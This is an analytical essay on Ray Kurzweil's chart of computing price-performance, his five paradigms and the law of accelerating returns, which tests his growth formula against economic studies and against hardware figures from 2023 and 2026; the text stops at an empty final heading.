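# Kurzweil's Five Paradigms of Computing and the Law of Accelerating Returns

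## What did Kurzweil say the history of computing shows?

Ray Kurzweil argued that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He named this the law of accelerating returns. The best-known evidence for it is his chart of computing machines from across the twentieth century, which tracks price-performance, or how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. On the chart, price-performance grows at a rising rate through five successive technologies, from the mechanical calculators of the early 1900s to the microchip. Kurzweil calls each of these technologies a paradigm. Moore's law, the well-known trend in the chip industry, describes only the fifth paradigm, the microchip.

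Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has worked on artificial intelligence for more than sixty years. He has invented technologies for text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis. He set out the chart and the law in a 1999 book, a 2001 essay and a 2005 book, and redrew the chart in 2024. He also used the trend to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

### Moore's law and the arithmetic of growth

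Gordon Moore, later the chairman of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit (a single chip made with many transistors on it) was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. Over ten years, a chip with 1,000 components would reach about a million if the number doubled every year, but only 32,000 if it doubled every two years. Some people quote eighteen months instead, but Kurzweil (1999) reports in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that Moore denied having given that figure, and adds that twenty-four months fits the data better.

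Intervals like these are doubling times, meaning the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each unit of time. Something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. On an ordinary graph, such growth looks flat for a long while and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic plot, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same vertical distance, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

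Kurzweil's more unusual claim is that computing has grown double exponentially. In a book appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he defines this as exponential growth whose rate itself grows exponentially. A quantity that grows tenfold every decade multiplies by 1,000 in thirty years. If the number of powers of ten it gains instead doubles each decade, it grows by a factor of 10 in the first decade, 100 in the second and 10,000 in the third, for a total of ten million. On a logarithmic plot, double exponential growth curves upward. Its doubling time can only be given at a particular date. It has no single doubling time, a point that the forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) makes against forecasts that quote one.

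### Five paradigms, forty-nine machines

The 1999 chart has forty-nine machines on it, and Kurzweil sorted them by the device that did the calculating.

The first five, dated 1900 to 1928, are calculators and tabulators that worked with moving parts such as gears and counters. They include the Hollerith tabulator of 1908, which processed punched cards, and the Monroe calculator of 1911. The entry for 1900 is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. Kurzweil called this group "mechanical" in 1999. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he called it electromechanical, which is the usual name for the first paradigm.

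Relays came second. A relay is a switch in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact, and the chart has three computers built from them: the Zuse 2 of 1939, the Bell Calculator Model 1 of 1940 and the Zuse 3 of 1941. Vacuum tubes are much faster because they switch a current without a moving contact. The chart has eleven tube machines from 1943 to 1955, starting with Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, and ENIAC, which Kurzweil dates to 1946. The fourth paradigm is the discrete transistor, a solid switch that manufacturers made individually and wired together with others. Twelve machines from 1958 to 1966 use it, including the IBM 7090 and the DEC PDP-8. The remaining eighteen machines use integrated circuits, from the DEC PDP-10 of 1968 through the Apple II of 1977 to a Pentium II personal computer of 1998.

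The paradigms overlapped. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil described how engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, transistors were already used in radios and other niche products, and computing switched to them. Kurzweil's chart shows four such transitions, but his reasons for expecting more come from his theory.

Kurzweil compared computers by calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars. This measure applies to both a punched-card tabulator and a Pentium, while a transistor count does not. Kurzweil (2001) also explains in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that transistor counts miss much of what makes computers better. Designers have also learned to start one instruction before the previous one has finished (pipelining), to run many calculations side by side, and to keep the data a processor needs most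 often in a small, fast memory close by. Speed per unit of cost reflects all of these gains.

Kurzweil's choice of measure also explains why his doubling times are shorter than Moore's. He writes in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that halving the area of a transistor every two years puts twice as many on a chip and lets each one run twice as fast, while the price of the chip stays about the same. For many uses, the same money therefore buys four times as much computing every two years, which is a doubling every year.

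### The line that bends

Kurzweil was fairly cautious about the shape of the curve at first. In 1999 he fitted a fourth-order polynomial, which can bend several times, to the logarithms of the data. He wrote that a straight line "is close to what I got", though on careful inspection the curve was "bending slightly upward". He offered two readings, one with a second level of exponential growth and one with a single level, and said that even the second, more conservative reading extended the trend back well before the integrated circuit.

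In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil dropped the hedge he had made two years earlier and presented the upward bend as a discovery. He wrote that when he plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, he found "another exponential curve" where he might have expected a straight line. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year at the time of writing. The evidence for the bend depends heavily on the early machines, because the bend is a contrast between slow early growth and faster later growth. Only eight of the forty-nine machines date from before 1943.

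The essay also gives a formula. With "cps" for calculations per second, it amounts to

log10(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The fraction (year − 1900)/100 rises from 0 in 1900 to 1 in 2000, so 3.4 raised to that fraction rises from 1 to 3.4. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives −5 for 1900 and 9.4 for 2000. Used as exponents of ten, these give a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second for $1,000 in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 2000. In 1950, where the fraction is one half, the square root of 3.4 is 1.844. The same steps then give an exponent of 0.06, or about 1.2 calculations per second for $1,000.

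In 1900 the formula's slope is 0.0734 powers of ten per year, and the slope grows in proportion to the formula's power of 3.4. One doubling is 0.301 powers of ten, so dividing 0.301 by the slope gives the doubling time in years.

| Year | Power of ten | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.00 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1925 | −2.85 | 0.0014 | 3.0 years |
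| 1950 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1975 | 4.02 | 10,500 | 1.6 years |
| 2000 | 9.40 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |

The formula and the verbal summary agree well for most of the century. The formula gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. The two differ slightly at the end of the century, because the formula does not reach a doubling time of one year until about 2015.

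The figure for 2000, in the last row of the table, is not strictly comparable with those above it. Kurzweil notes that his values from 2000 onward assume the simple operations of a neural network (a program loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells), which he reckoned were cheaper than a conventional processor's calculations by a factor of at least 100. This may partly explain why the formula gives a larger increase than the 1999 book. In the book, Kurzweil said that computers had become about a hundred million times more powerful for the same cost in half a century, while the formula gives a factor of about two billion between 1950 and 2000.

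*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) keeps every digit of the formula, and its appendix repeats the three doubling times. The book has two versions of the chart, one covering the twentieth century and the other extending the curve through the twenty-first.

### What came from Moravec

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil names Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Waltz among those who noticed in the 1980s that computing power had been growing exponentially since long before the chip. He also took some of his data from Moravec. The sources listed for the 2005 chart, *Moore's Law: The Fifth Paradigm*, include Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and a list of processors that Moravec kept online, along with histories of computing, computer magazines and hobbyists' chronologies. The same sources are listed for *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first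 Century*, the chart that runs to the end of the twenty-first century.

Moravec had long been making such charts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a retrospective on his own forecasts, he recalls one from 1974 that showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He published his fullest version in *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), a year before Kurzweil's first. It plotted the power per unit of cost of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997, three times as many as Kurzweil used, under the heading "Faster than exponential growth in computing power". Moravec found that the doubling time had fallen from two years to one year over three decades.

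Moravec's summary also allows a rough check on Kurzweil's 2001 formula. Moravec put the gain from 1900 to 1940 at a thousandfold over calculation by hand, and the gain from 1940 to 1980 at a millionfold. The formula gives about 6,000-fold for the first period and 1.5-million-fold for the second. The estimates are close for figures that span so many powers of ten, particularly after 1940, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two men used some of the same numbers.

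Kurzweil's own contributions seem to be the formula, the division of the trend into five paradigms ending with Moore's law, and the general law that he took the curve to illustrate.

### The 2024 chart

The newest version of the chart appears in the introduction to Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). It covers 1939 to 2023 and omits the mechanical calculators. Kurzweil says this makes the machines easier to compare, since they all belong to the era of programmable computers, and adds that approximate figures for earlier devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. The unit is now computations per second per 2023 dollar, instead of per $1,000. The new chart shows the best price-performance achieved to date, whereas the 1999 chart showed a selection of notable machines.

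Kurzweil's description of the curve has also changed. The introduction refers to exponential growth "shown as a roughly straight line" on the logarithmic scale, and the next chapter gives a single doubling time of about sixteen months. In an interview that June, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he went further, calling it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", with the same exponential gain every year. A straight line on that scale means a constant growth rate, so this description leaves out the second level of exponential growth that the 2001 essay and the 2005 book emphasized.

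Kurzweil's figures are consistent with slight acceleration. In the interview he gave 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine. That is about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every eighteen to nineteen months. The book gives an 11,200-fold gain since 2005, or one doubling every sixteen months. Starting in 1939 leaves out the decades when growth was slowest, which alone would make the curve somewhat straighter. But the 2001 formula also bends steeply after 1939, with its doubling time falling from two and a half years in 1939 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

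## Why did he expect the growth to outlast each technology?

Kurzweil expected another technology to take over from the microchip because he thought the growth came from the way technology develops, not from any property of chips. He set out the four main premises of this argument in the 2001 essay, among other observations about evolution.

Kurzweil expected the growth to continue partly because better tools help people build still better ones, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. He also held that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which produces a second level of exponential growth. He granted that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, and then levels off near a limit. But he held that approaching this limit brings on a shift to a new technology, so computing as a whole keeps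 growing.

Kurzweil acknowledged the objection that exponential growth uses up its resources, giving the example of rabbits in a new habitat such as Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. He answered that technology draws on two relatively unbounded resources: its own growing stock of tools, and the new options that human ingenuity and changing markets provide. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution, where he saw the same acceleration, from billions of years for the first cells to tens of millions for the major changes of the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared. Biology offers less support for his premise about money, because natural selection doesn't attract more investment when it succeeds.

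### Twenty thousand years of progress

The most striking conclusion Kurzweil drew from the law is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. The total is

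10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Counting each decade at its opening rate instead of its closing rate halves the total to 10,230 years, and a rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800. Kurzweil seems to have used closing rates, which also give exactly his figure of a century of progress in 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). Smooth growth would give only 67 years of progress in that time. He also thought the acceleration was itself speeding up, which would raise all these totals.

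A factor of two matters little here. Kurzweil's claim of a doubling every decade is weaker, because it does not come from the chart. It refers to the rate at which new approaches replace old ones across all of technology. Growth in computing does not match that pace by either of two measures. In his formula for computing, the exponential growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so it takes about 57 years to double. The absolute yearly gain in calculations per second was doubling every year or so by 2000. Kurzweil supported the broader claim mainly with examples, writing that such a shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2000. The result depends heavily on which changes one counts as shifts.

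### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil also gave a small mathematical model of computing. Let V be price-performance and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people design better computers:

V = aW
dW/dt = bV

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W grows, and a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W and V both have a constant doubling time.

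To get the upward bend, Kurzweil added N, the amount people spend on computation, and let knowledge grow in proportion to N times V. The equation for V is then

dV/dt = abN × V

The growth rate of V is now abN, so doubling the spending halves the doubling time. If N itself grows exponentially, from N0 at a rate g, the solution is

V = V0 × exp[(abN0/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

where exp[x] means e raised to the power x. This has an exponential inside an exponent, which makes it a double exponential, as Kurzweil wanted. But he printed a different solution. Apart from constant multipliers, his version is (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t). Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C3^(C6·C7·t²), and its growth rate rises in a straight line instead of exponentially.

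The two forms differ greatly over a century. Suppose a quantity grows tenfold in its first decade. With t squared in the exponent, it gains another 3, 5 and 7 powers of ten in the next three decades, for a total of 100 after ten decades. With a growth rate that doubles every decade, it gains 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 1,023. The slip does not undermine the model, because the correct solution of his assumptions is a double exponential, and so is the formula he fitted to the data.

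In the correct solution, better tools alone give a constant doubling time, and only rising spending shortens it. The growth rate in the fitted formula increases 3.4-fold per century. In the model, that rate is proportional to spending, N, so N should have grown by only 1.2% a year, which is slower than most estimates of growth in the economy as a whole. If spending on computing grew faster than that, as it surely did after the 1940s, the model predicts a sharper acceleration than Kurzweil found, so something must have been holding the growth back.

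### Diminishing returns

The most likely candidate is that knowledge has diminishing returns. Kurzweil thought his assumption that V is proportional to W was conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit design and a better way of scheduling instructions each multiply V by some factor. But engineers may make the easy improvements first. We can allow for this by making V proportional to W^p, with p below 1.

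With constant spending, V then grows as t^(p/(1−p)), which is slower than exponential. If p is one half, V grows linearly. Even if p is 0.9, V grows as the ninth power of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If spending grows exponentially, V does too, but its percentage growth rate stays constant.

| Returns to knowledge | Constant spending | Exponentially growing spending |
|---|---|---|
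| Proportional (p = 1) | Exponential | Double exponential |
| Diminishing (p below 1) | Slower than exponential | Exponential |

The chip industry's history looks like the bottom right-hand cell. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year. Density kept doubling roughly every two years because companies kept hiring more researchers.

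If N stands for research effort, Kurzweil's equations imply that an 18-fold rise in N should have cut a doubling time of two years to about six weeks. This is a rough test, since chip density is not price-performance and a count of researchers is not total spending on computation. Still, the gap between six weeks and two years is enormous. A modest change to the model, setting p to about 0.84, closes it, because research effort growing at 6.8% a year then gives a steady doubling every two years.

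Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the way Bloom and colleagues frame their result. After some 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips were about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together. *Must-Read* argues that this would naturally take more people than the first doubling did, so "harder" is the wrong word and exponential growth from constant effort was never a sensible baseline. That seems a fair criticism of the paper's title, but it does not help Kurzweil, whose model treats exponential growth from constant spending as the normal case.

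Kurzweil used the premise about money only to explain why growth sped up. But with diminishing returns, the industry needs rising resources just to keep growth exponential, and no industry's resources can outgrow the economy forever.

### Who kept paying?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi argued that chipmakers had enjoyed unusual economic conditions that would not last. In the mid-1960s they could already make chips more complex than they could find uses for. Each complex design suited few customers, so its design cost was hard to recover. Pocket calculators and memory chips solved the problem for a time, because both sold in large numbers and were simple to design. The microprocessor then let manufacturers sell one general-purpose chip to everyone and leave much of the design work to programmers.

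Demand ran short again in 1984 and 1985. Manufacturers had built too many factories, prices collapsed, and Intel withdrew from its main memory-chip business. Tuomi credits the IBM PC and Microsoft with rescuing the industry that time, and the World Wide Web with doing so in the mid-1990s. Arnold Kling's summary in *The Pessimist*, that improvements in computing are a response to demand, oversimplifies Tuomi's view. In Tuomi's account, supply exceeded demand for long periods, and inventions outside the industry repeatedly created uses for the surplus. He expected this to become harder once computing made up more than a couple of percent of national economies.

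Kurzweil's theory allows him to answer this, because he had already counted changing markets among the resources that keep innovation going. He could treat the calculator, the PC and the web as examples of his law. But the law does not predict when the next such product will arrive or how large its market will be.

Others have explained the steady pace by planning. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", and rejects this explanation as too shallow. But competition did lead manufacturers to treat the trend as a schedule, because those that fell behind it lost sales and those that tried to get ahead of it could lose sales too. From 1976 to 1979, five Japanese electronics companies ran a joint research programme on advanced chips, with government money. They then brought the next generation of memory chips to market almost two years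 before most American firms, which had attempted a more ambitious design and run into delays. By 1983 Japanese companies held about three quarters of the world market for these chips.

A shared target helps explain why progress in chips was so regular. It cannot explain growth before Moore published his observation in 1965, and it works only where the technology has room to improve. Carmakers could agree to double fuel economy every two years, but they would soon fail. Chipmakers had an unusual advantage because a chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and making those parts smaller improved almost everything at once.

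They also had to pay for the factories. The cost of a new chip plant has doubled roughly every four years, and Tuomi notes that it had reached $2 billion by 2002. Whether sales can keep up depends on how buyers respond to falling prices. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), framed this as a question about the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. As computing gets cheaper, total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

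If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 1.2, people buy 2.3 times as much computing and spend 15% more on it. If the elasticity is 0.8, they buy 1.7 times as much and spend 13% less. Kurzweil's premise that success draws in resources therefore means that the elasticity is above one. At exactly one, cheaper computing does not raise spending, and any increase has to come from growth in the wider economy.

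Quiggin's own interest was in economic growth. If the elasticity were above one, computing would take up a rising share of the economy and pull overall growth up towards its own pace. If it were below one, computing would become almost free and stop mattering for growth. Growth could continue at around 3% a year only if the elasticity were very close to one, so he called the situation a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be slightly above one. He also argued that it might stay close to one because some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computation for each further improvement.

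The debate about AI and growth led Quiggin to republish his review of Kurzweil's book in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he applied its argument to spending on data centres. He now described the elasticity as having been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy stayed broadly constant. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money would be lost, but he added that no one could tell for sure. If he is right about the past, Kurzweil's second level of growth came almost entirely from the growth of the economy.

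### No special point on the curve

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, objected in an essay on his site The Technium that an exponential curve always seems to be about to take off "just about now". Moving ten years along the curve multiplies every value by the same constant, which rescaling the vertical axis undoes, so the curve looks the same from any point. Someone who drew the chart in 1950 would have seen the same explosive growth ahead as someone who drew it in 2000.

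Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded Kelly's mathematical point but replied that the effects of growth can change abruptly even when the curve does not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings, the consequences were far greater. This answers Kelly well, but it means that the turning point depends on what people can do with the technology and cannot be located from the curve alone.

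In the same reply, Kurzweil said that before extending even a straight line on a logarithmic plot, one must make sure that technologies to support further growth are available and will not reach their own limits. By that standard, the case for a sixth paradigm has to rest on the candidate technologies, because the past trend is not enough.

### Four successions and a fifth

An S-curve arises when growth is proportional both to what a technology has already achieved and to the room it has left to improve. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argues that all growth in nature follows S-curves, under the heading "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he thought that a chain of them adds up to a continuing exponential. A chain can do this if each new technology raises the ceiling by a similar factor and arrives after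 a similar interval. For the growth rate itself to rise, the factors must get larger or the intervals shorter.

The intervals between paradigms on Kurzweil's chart do not get shorter. Its first relay, vacuum-tube, transistor and integrated-circuit machines are 4, 15 and 10 years apart, and integrated circuits have now lasted 58 years. Computing, his best-documented case, therefore does not support his claim that paradigm shifts speed up across technology as a whole, though it does not refute it either.

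Four successful handovers are also a small sample. By a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, four successes in four trials give a five-in-six chance of another success and a five-in-eight chance of three more in a row. Even these estimates may be too high, because the rule treats the handovers as similar, independent trials. Kurzweil picked the paradigms afterwards from a technology already known to have succeeded, and a field in which no successor appeared would not have produced such a chart.

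There is physical room for more growth, perhaps for decades, but not for all the growth Kurzweil projected. In a comment on John Q's *Singularity draft review* (2005), Tyler Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy during this century. His formula, however, gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. To reach that figure, $1,000 would have to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of Lloyd's ideal computer.

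In 2001, Kurzweil called the next technology "obvious". He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He reasoned that the brain's components are slow and that it gets its power from working in parallel, in three dimensions, while chips were flat. He singled out carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a brain. His other candidates were three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, DNA and quantum computing. According to Emerson, Kurzweil expressed the most confidence in nanotubes in the 2005 book.

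Nanotubes have not replaced silicon in commercial processors. When heat stopped engineers from raising clock speeds much further in the early 2000s, they put several processors on one chip and ran them in parallel. Graphics processors, first developed to draw images, took this much further, with thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. Specialised AI chips dropped many general-purpose functions to make room for circuits that do the multiplications neural networks need. Manufacturers also began to stack memory chips and place them next to the processor, which lets data move faster between memory and processor.

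Kurzweil was right that parallel processing and building in three dimensions would matter, but computers still use silicon integrated circuits. Since he defined his paradigms by device, graphics processors and AI chips belong to the fifth, and the shift to a sixth that he predicted has not yet happened. Calling these chips the sixth paradigm would mean counting changes in a chip's arrangement as well as changes of device, and the earlier history would then contain many more than five paradigms.

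## Do the data support the curve?

Computing became vastly cheaper during the twentieth century by every measure. Researchers disagree about when the gains happened and whether they sped up smoothly, as Kurzweil's formula requires.

In 2003 Ilkka Tuomi, who had earlier written about the economics of Moore's law, challenged some of the entries on Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil had plotted Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine at 1900, about half a century too late. He had also priced the IBM 7090 at $3 million, while the historian Paul Ceruzzi put the price between $1.6 million and $2 million. Kurzweil replied that removing both machines hardly changes the trend.

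He was clearly right about the IBM 7090. The lower price would raise the machine's price-performance by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, which is less than one doubling on a curve that rises by about 48 doublings in a century. The Analytical Engine matters more because the chart has so few early machines and would begin in 1908 without it.

Kurzweil also corrected Tuomi's arithmetic. Tuomi had written that a price falling by 32% a year takes thirty months to halve, but it takes less than twenty-two. A quantity growing by 32% a year doubles in about thirty months, so Tuomi seems to have treated a 32% fall in price as a 32% gain in computing per dollar. The gain is 47%, because 1 divided by 0.68 is 1.47.

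The two men also meant different things by "exponential". Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Tuomi used the word strictly and Kurzweil very loosely. Kurzweil answered Tuomi by comparing two computers. The one he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The one he had recently bought for $2,000 ran a billion. Kurzweil wrote that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi were right. But Tuomi had not denied that computers improved enormously, and comparing two machines cannot show whether the growth between them was steady.

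### Before and after 1945

In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), the economist William Nordhaus built a separate series from 187 devices. He began with Moravec's data, found some of it inaccurate and set out to check all of it against original sources. Unlike Kurzweil, he estimated the cost of a calculation, including the cost of running the machine, and used calculation by hand as his baseline.

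Nordhaus found that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. The trend broke sharply around 1940, and computer power then grew by nearly 50% a year until 2002. The later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), covers 253 devices and puts the break at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

He had to link several different speed tests to cover such a long period, so he checked the result directly. A colleague timed a Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this measure, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

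The table below converts the yearly price declines in the 2007 paper into doubling times for price-performance and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Nordhaus | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear growth | 3.1 years (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
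| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Nordhaus's estimates show roughly 3-trillion-fold growth from 1945 to 2006, compared with roughly 350-billion-fold under Kurzweil's formula. But growth did not accelerate steadily in these estimates. It slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and then became faster than ever.

The large disagreement is over the formula's 6,000-fold gain between 1900 and 1940. Part of it comes from the starting date. If the count starts in 1908, with the first machine on the chart that anyone built, the formula gives a gain of about 1,500-fold. Errors in the early data could account for some of the rest, since Nordhaus found that estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three.

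The two measures also differ for early calculators. A 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs found that a clerk with an adding machine was about six times as fast as a clerk without one. If the adding machine then halves in price, Kurzweil's measure doubles, because it divides speed by the price of the machine. But the cost of a calculation falls by less than half, because the clerk still has to be paid.

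Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the smoothness of Kurzweil's formula. The typical machine of the 1940s in Nordhaus's data was more than 90 times as powerful as the typical machine of 1900 to 1939. A smooth curve has to spread some of that sudden gain over the earlier decades. If Nordhaus is right, the fast growth began with the first electronic computers and continued through transistors and integrated circuits, so the mechanical calculators were not the start of an accelerating trend.

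### Is the bend real?

In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues found support for faster-than-exponential growth. They tested six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information. In all six, they could reject a constant growth rate but not one that increased over time. This is good evidence against a single straight line on a logarithmic plot, but weaker evidence for a smooth bend, because a flat stretch followed by a steep one would also fail the test for a constant rate.

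Kurzweil often supported his curves by quoting R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis objected that a high R² does not show which curve fits best. When data rise by fourteen powers of ten, almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation.

Suppose the number of calculations per second per $1,000 had followed Kurzweil's formula exactly throughout the twentieth century, and someone fitted a straight line to the logarithms. The line would have a high R² of 0.976, yet it would be too low by a factor of 40 in 2000. Extended to 2023, it would give about 10^11, while the formula gives about 10^16.

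Modis also noticed that Kurzweil found double exponentials only when he divided performance by price. Modis expected both to follow S-curves, and the ratio of two S-curves can grow more slowly than a simple exponential. The data since 2000 are a better test than R² because Kurzweil did not have them when he published the formula.

### The formula in 2023

For 2023 the formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performed about 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000 with 8-bit numbers, at a price of about $30,600 per chip. The formula is too high by a factor of about 80. It reaches the H100's level in 2017, so the hardware was about six years behind.

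The latest machine Kurzweil cited in 2024 falls short by about the same factor. Inflation explains a little of the gap. If the formula uses late-1990s dollars, its $1,000 is worth about $1,800 in 2023, and the shortfall drops to about 45-fold.

The result also depends on which calculations one counts. The next table uses prices and speeds from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* and the replies to it. The RTX 4090 ($1,600) and RX 7600 ($270) are graphics cards for video games.

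| Chip and type of calculation | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, general-purpose | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210 times |
| RX 7600, general-purpose | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135 times |
| H100, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10^14 | 80 times |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 times |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13 times |

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, while a 32-bit number can take more than four billion. Multiplying short numbers takes much less circuitry, so a chip can do many more such multiplications at once. Neural networks often work well with short numbers, but Nordhaus standardized his calculations to 32 bits, and by that standard an 8-bit multiplication should count for less. "Skipping zeros" means the chip leaves out half the multiplications, which works only if a network has zeros in the right places. All the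 speeds in the table are theoretical peaks, and real programs run more slowly, often because the chip has to wait for data from memory.

Prices are just as hard to interpret. One commenter cited a report that 80 to 90% of the H100's price was profit, and argued that without scarcity its price-performance would be about ten times higher. Another replied that the estimate might leave out testing, packaging and research, and added that AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had earned only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue, so it had little room to cut prices. But price-performance is based on what buyers pay, and in 2023 they paid the high price.

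A chip is also only one part of a computer, while most of the machines on Kurzweil's chart were whole computers. Nordhaus gives the example of a $218 processor that Dell sold in 2005 inside an $809 computer. Using the chip's price alone would have made that computer's performance per dollar look almost four times higher. For the same reason, counting only the price of a graphics card overstates the performance per dollar of modern hardware.

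The comparison is harder because Kurzweil noted that his figures from 2000 onward assume cheap neural-network calculations. If the formula already includes his hundredfold saving, it should be compared with the 8-bit rows. But he also presented the formula as a match to twentieth-century data, which were for conventional computers. If it describes conventional computers, the general-purpose rows are the better comparison, and the shortfall is larger.

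The formula has no jump at 2000 that could reflect a hundredfold saving. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computers were gaining a million instructions per second per $1,000 every day. With a doubling every year, this implies a level of about 530 million instructions per second per $1,000. The formula gives 2.5 billion for 2000, which is already about five times what conventional computers delivered by this estimate, but not 100 times.

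### The formula in 2026

By 2026 the formula's prediction rises another tenfold, to 1.1 × 10^17. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which succeeded the RTX 4090 in January 2025, lists at $1,999 and is rated at 838 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. That works out to 4.2 × 10^14 per $1,000, almost exactly the older card's figure. On this like-for-like comparison, the formula's error grows from 26-fold to about 260-fold.

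The newer card can also use 4-bit numbers, which take only sixteen values. Using these and skipping zeros, it reaches 1.7 × 10^15 per $1,000, but the formula's prediction is still too high by a factor of 65. Much of the recent improvement in headline figures has come from making each calculation simpler.

Memory has become a problem too. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that the capacity of standard memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, but only doubled between 2006 and 2010. In late 2025 memory prices rose steeply as companies building AI data centres competed for supply. This raised the price of complete machines even where processors had not become more expensive.

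### How fast has growth been?

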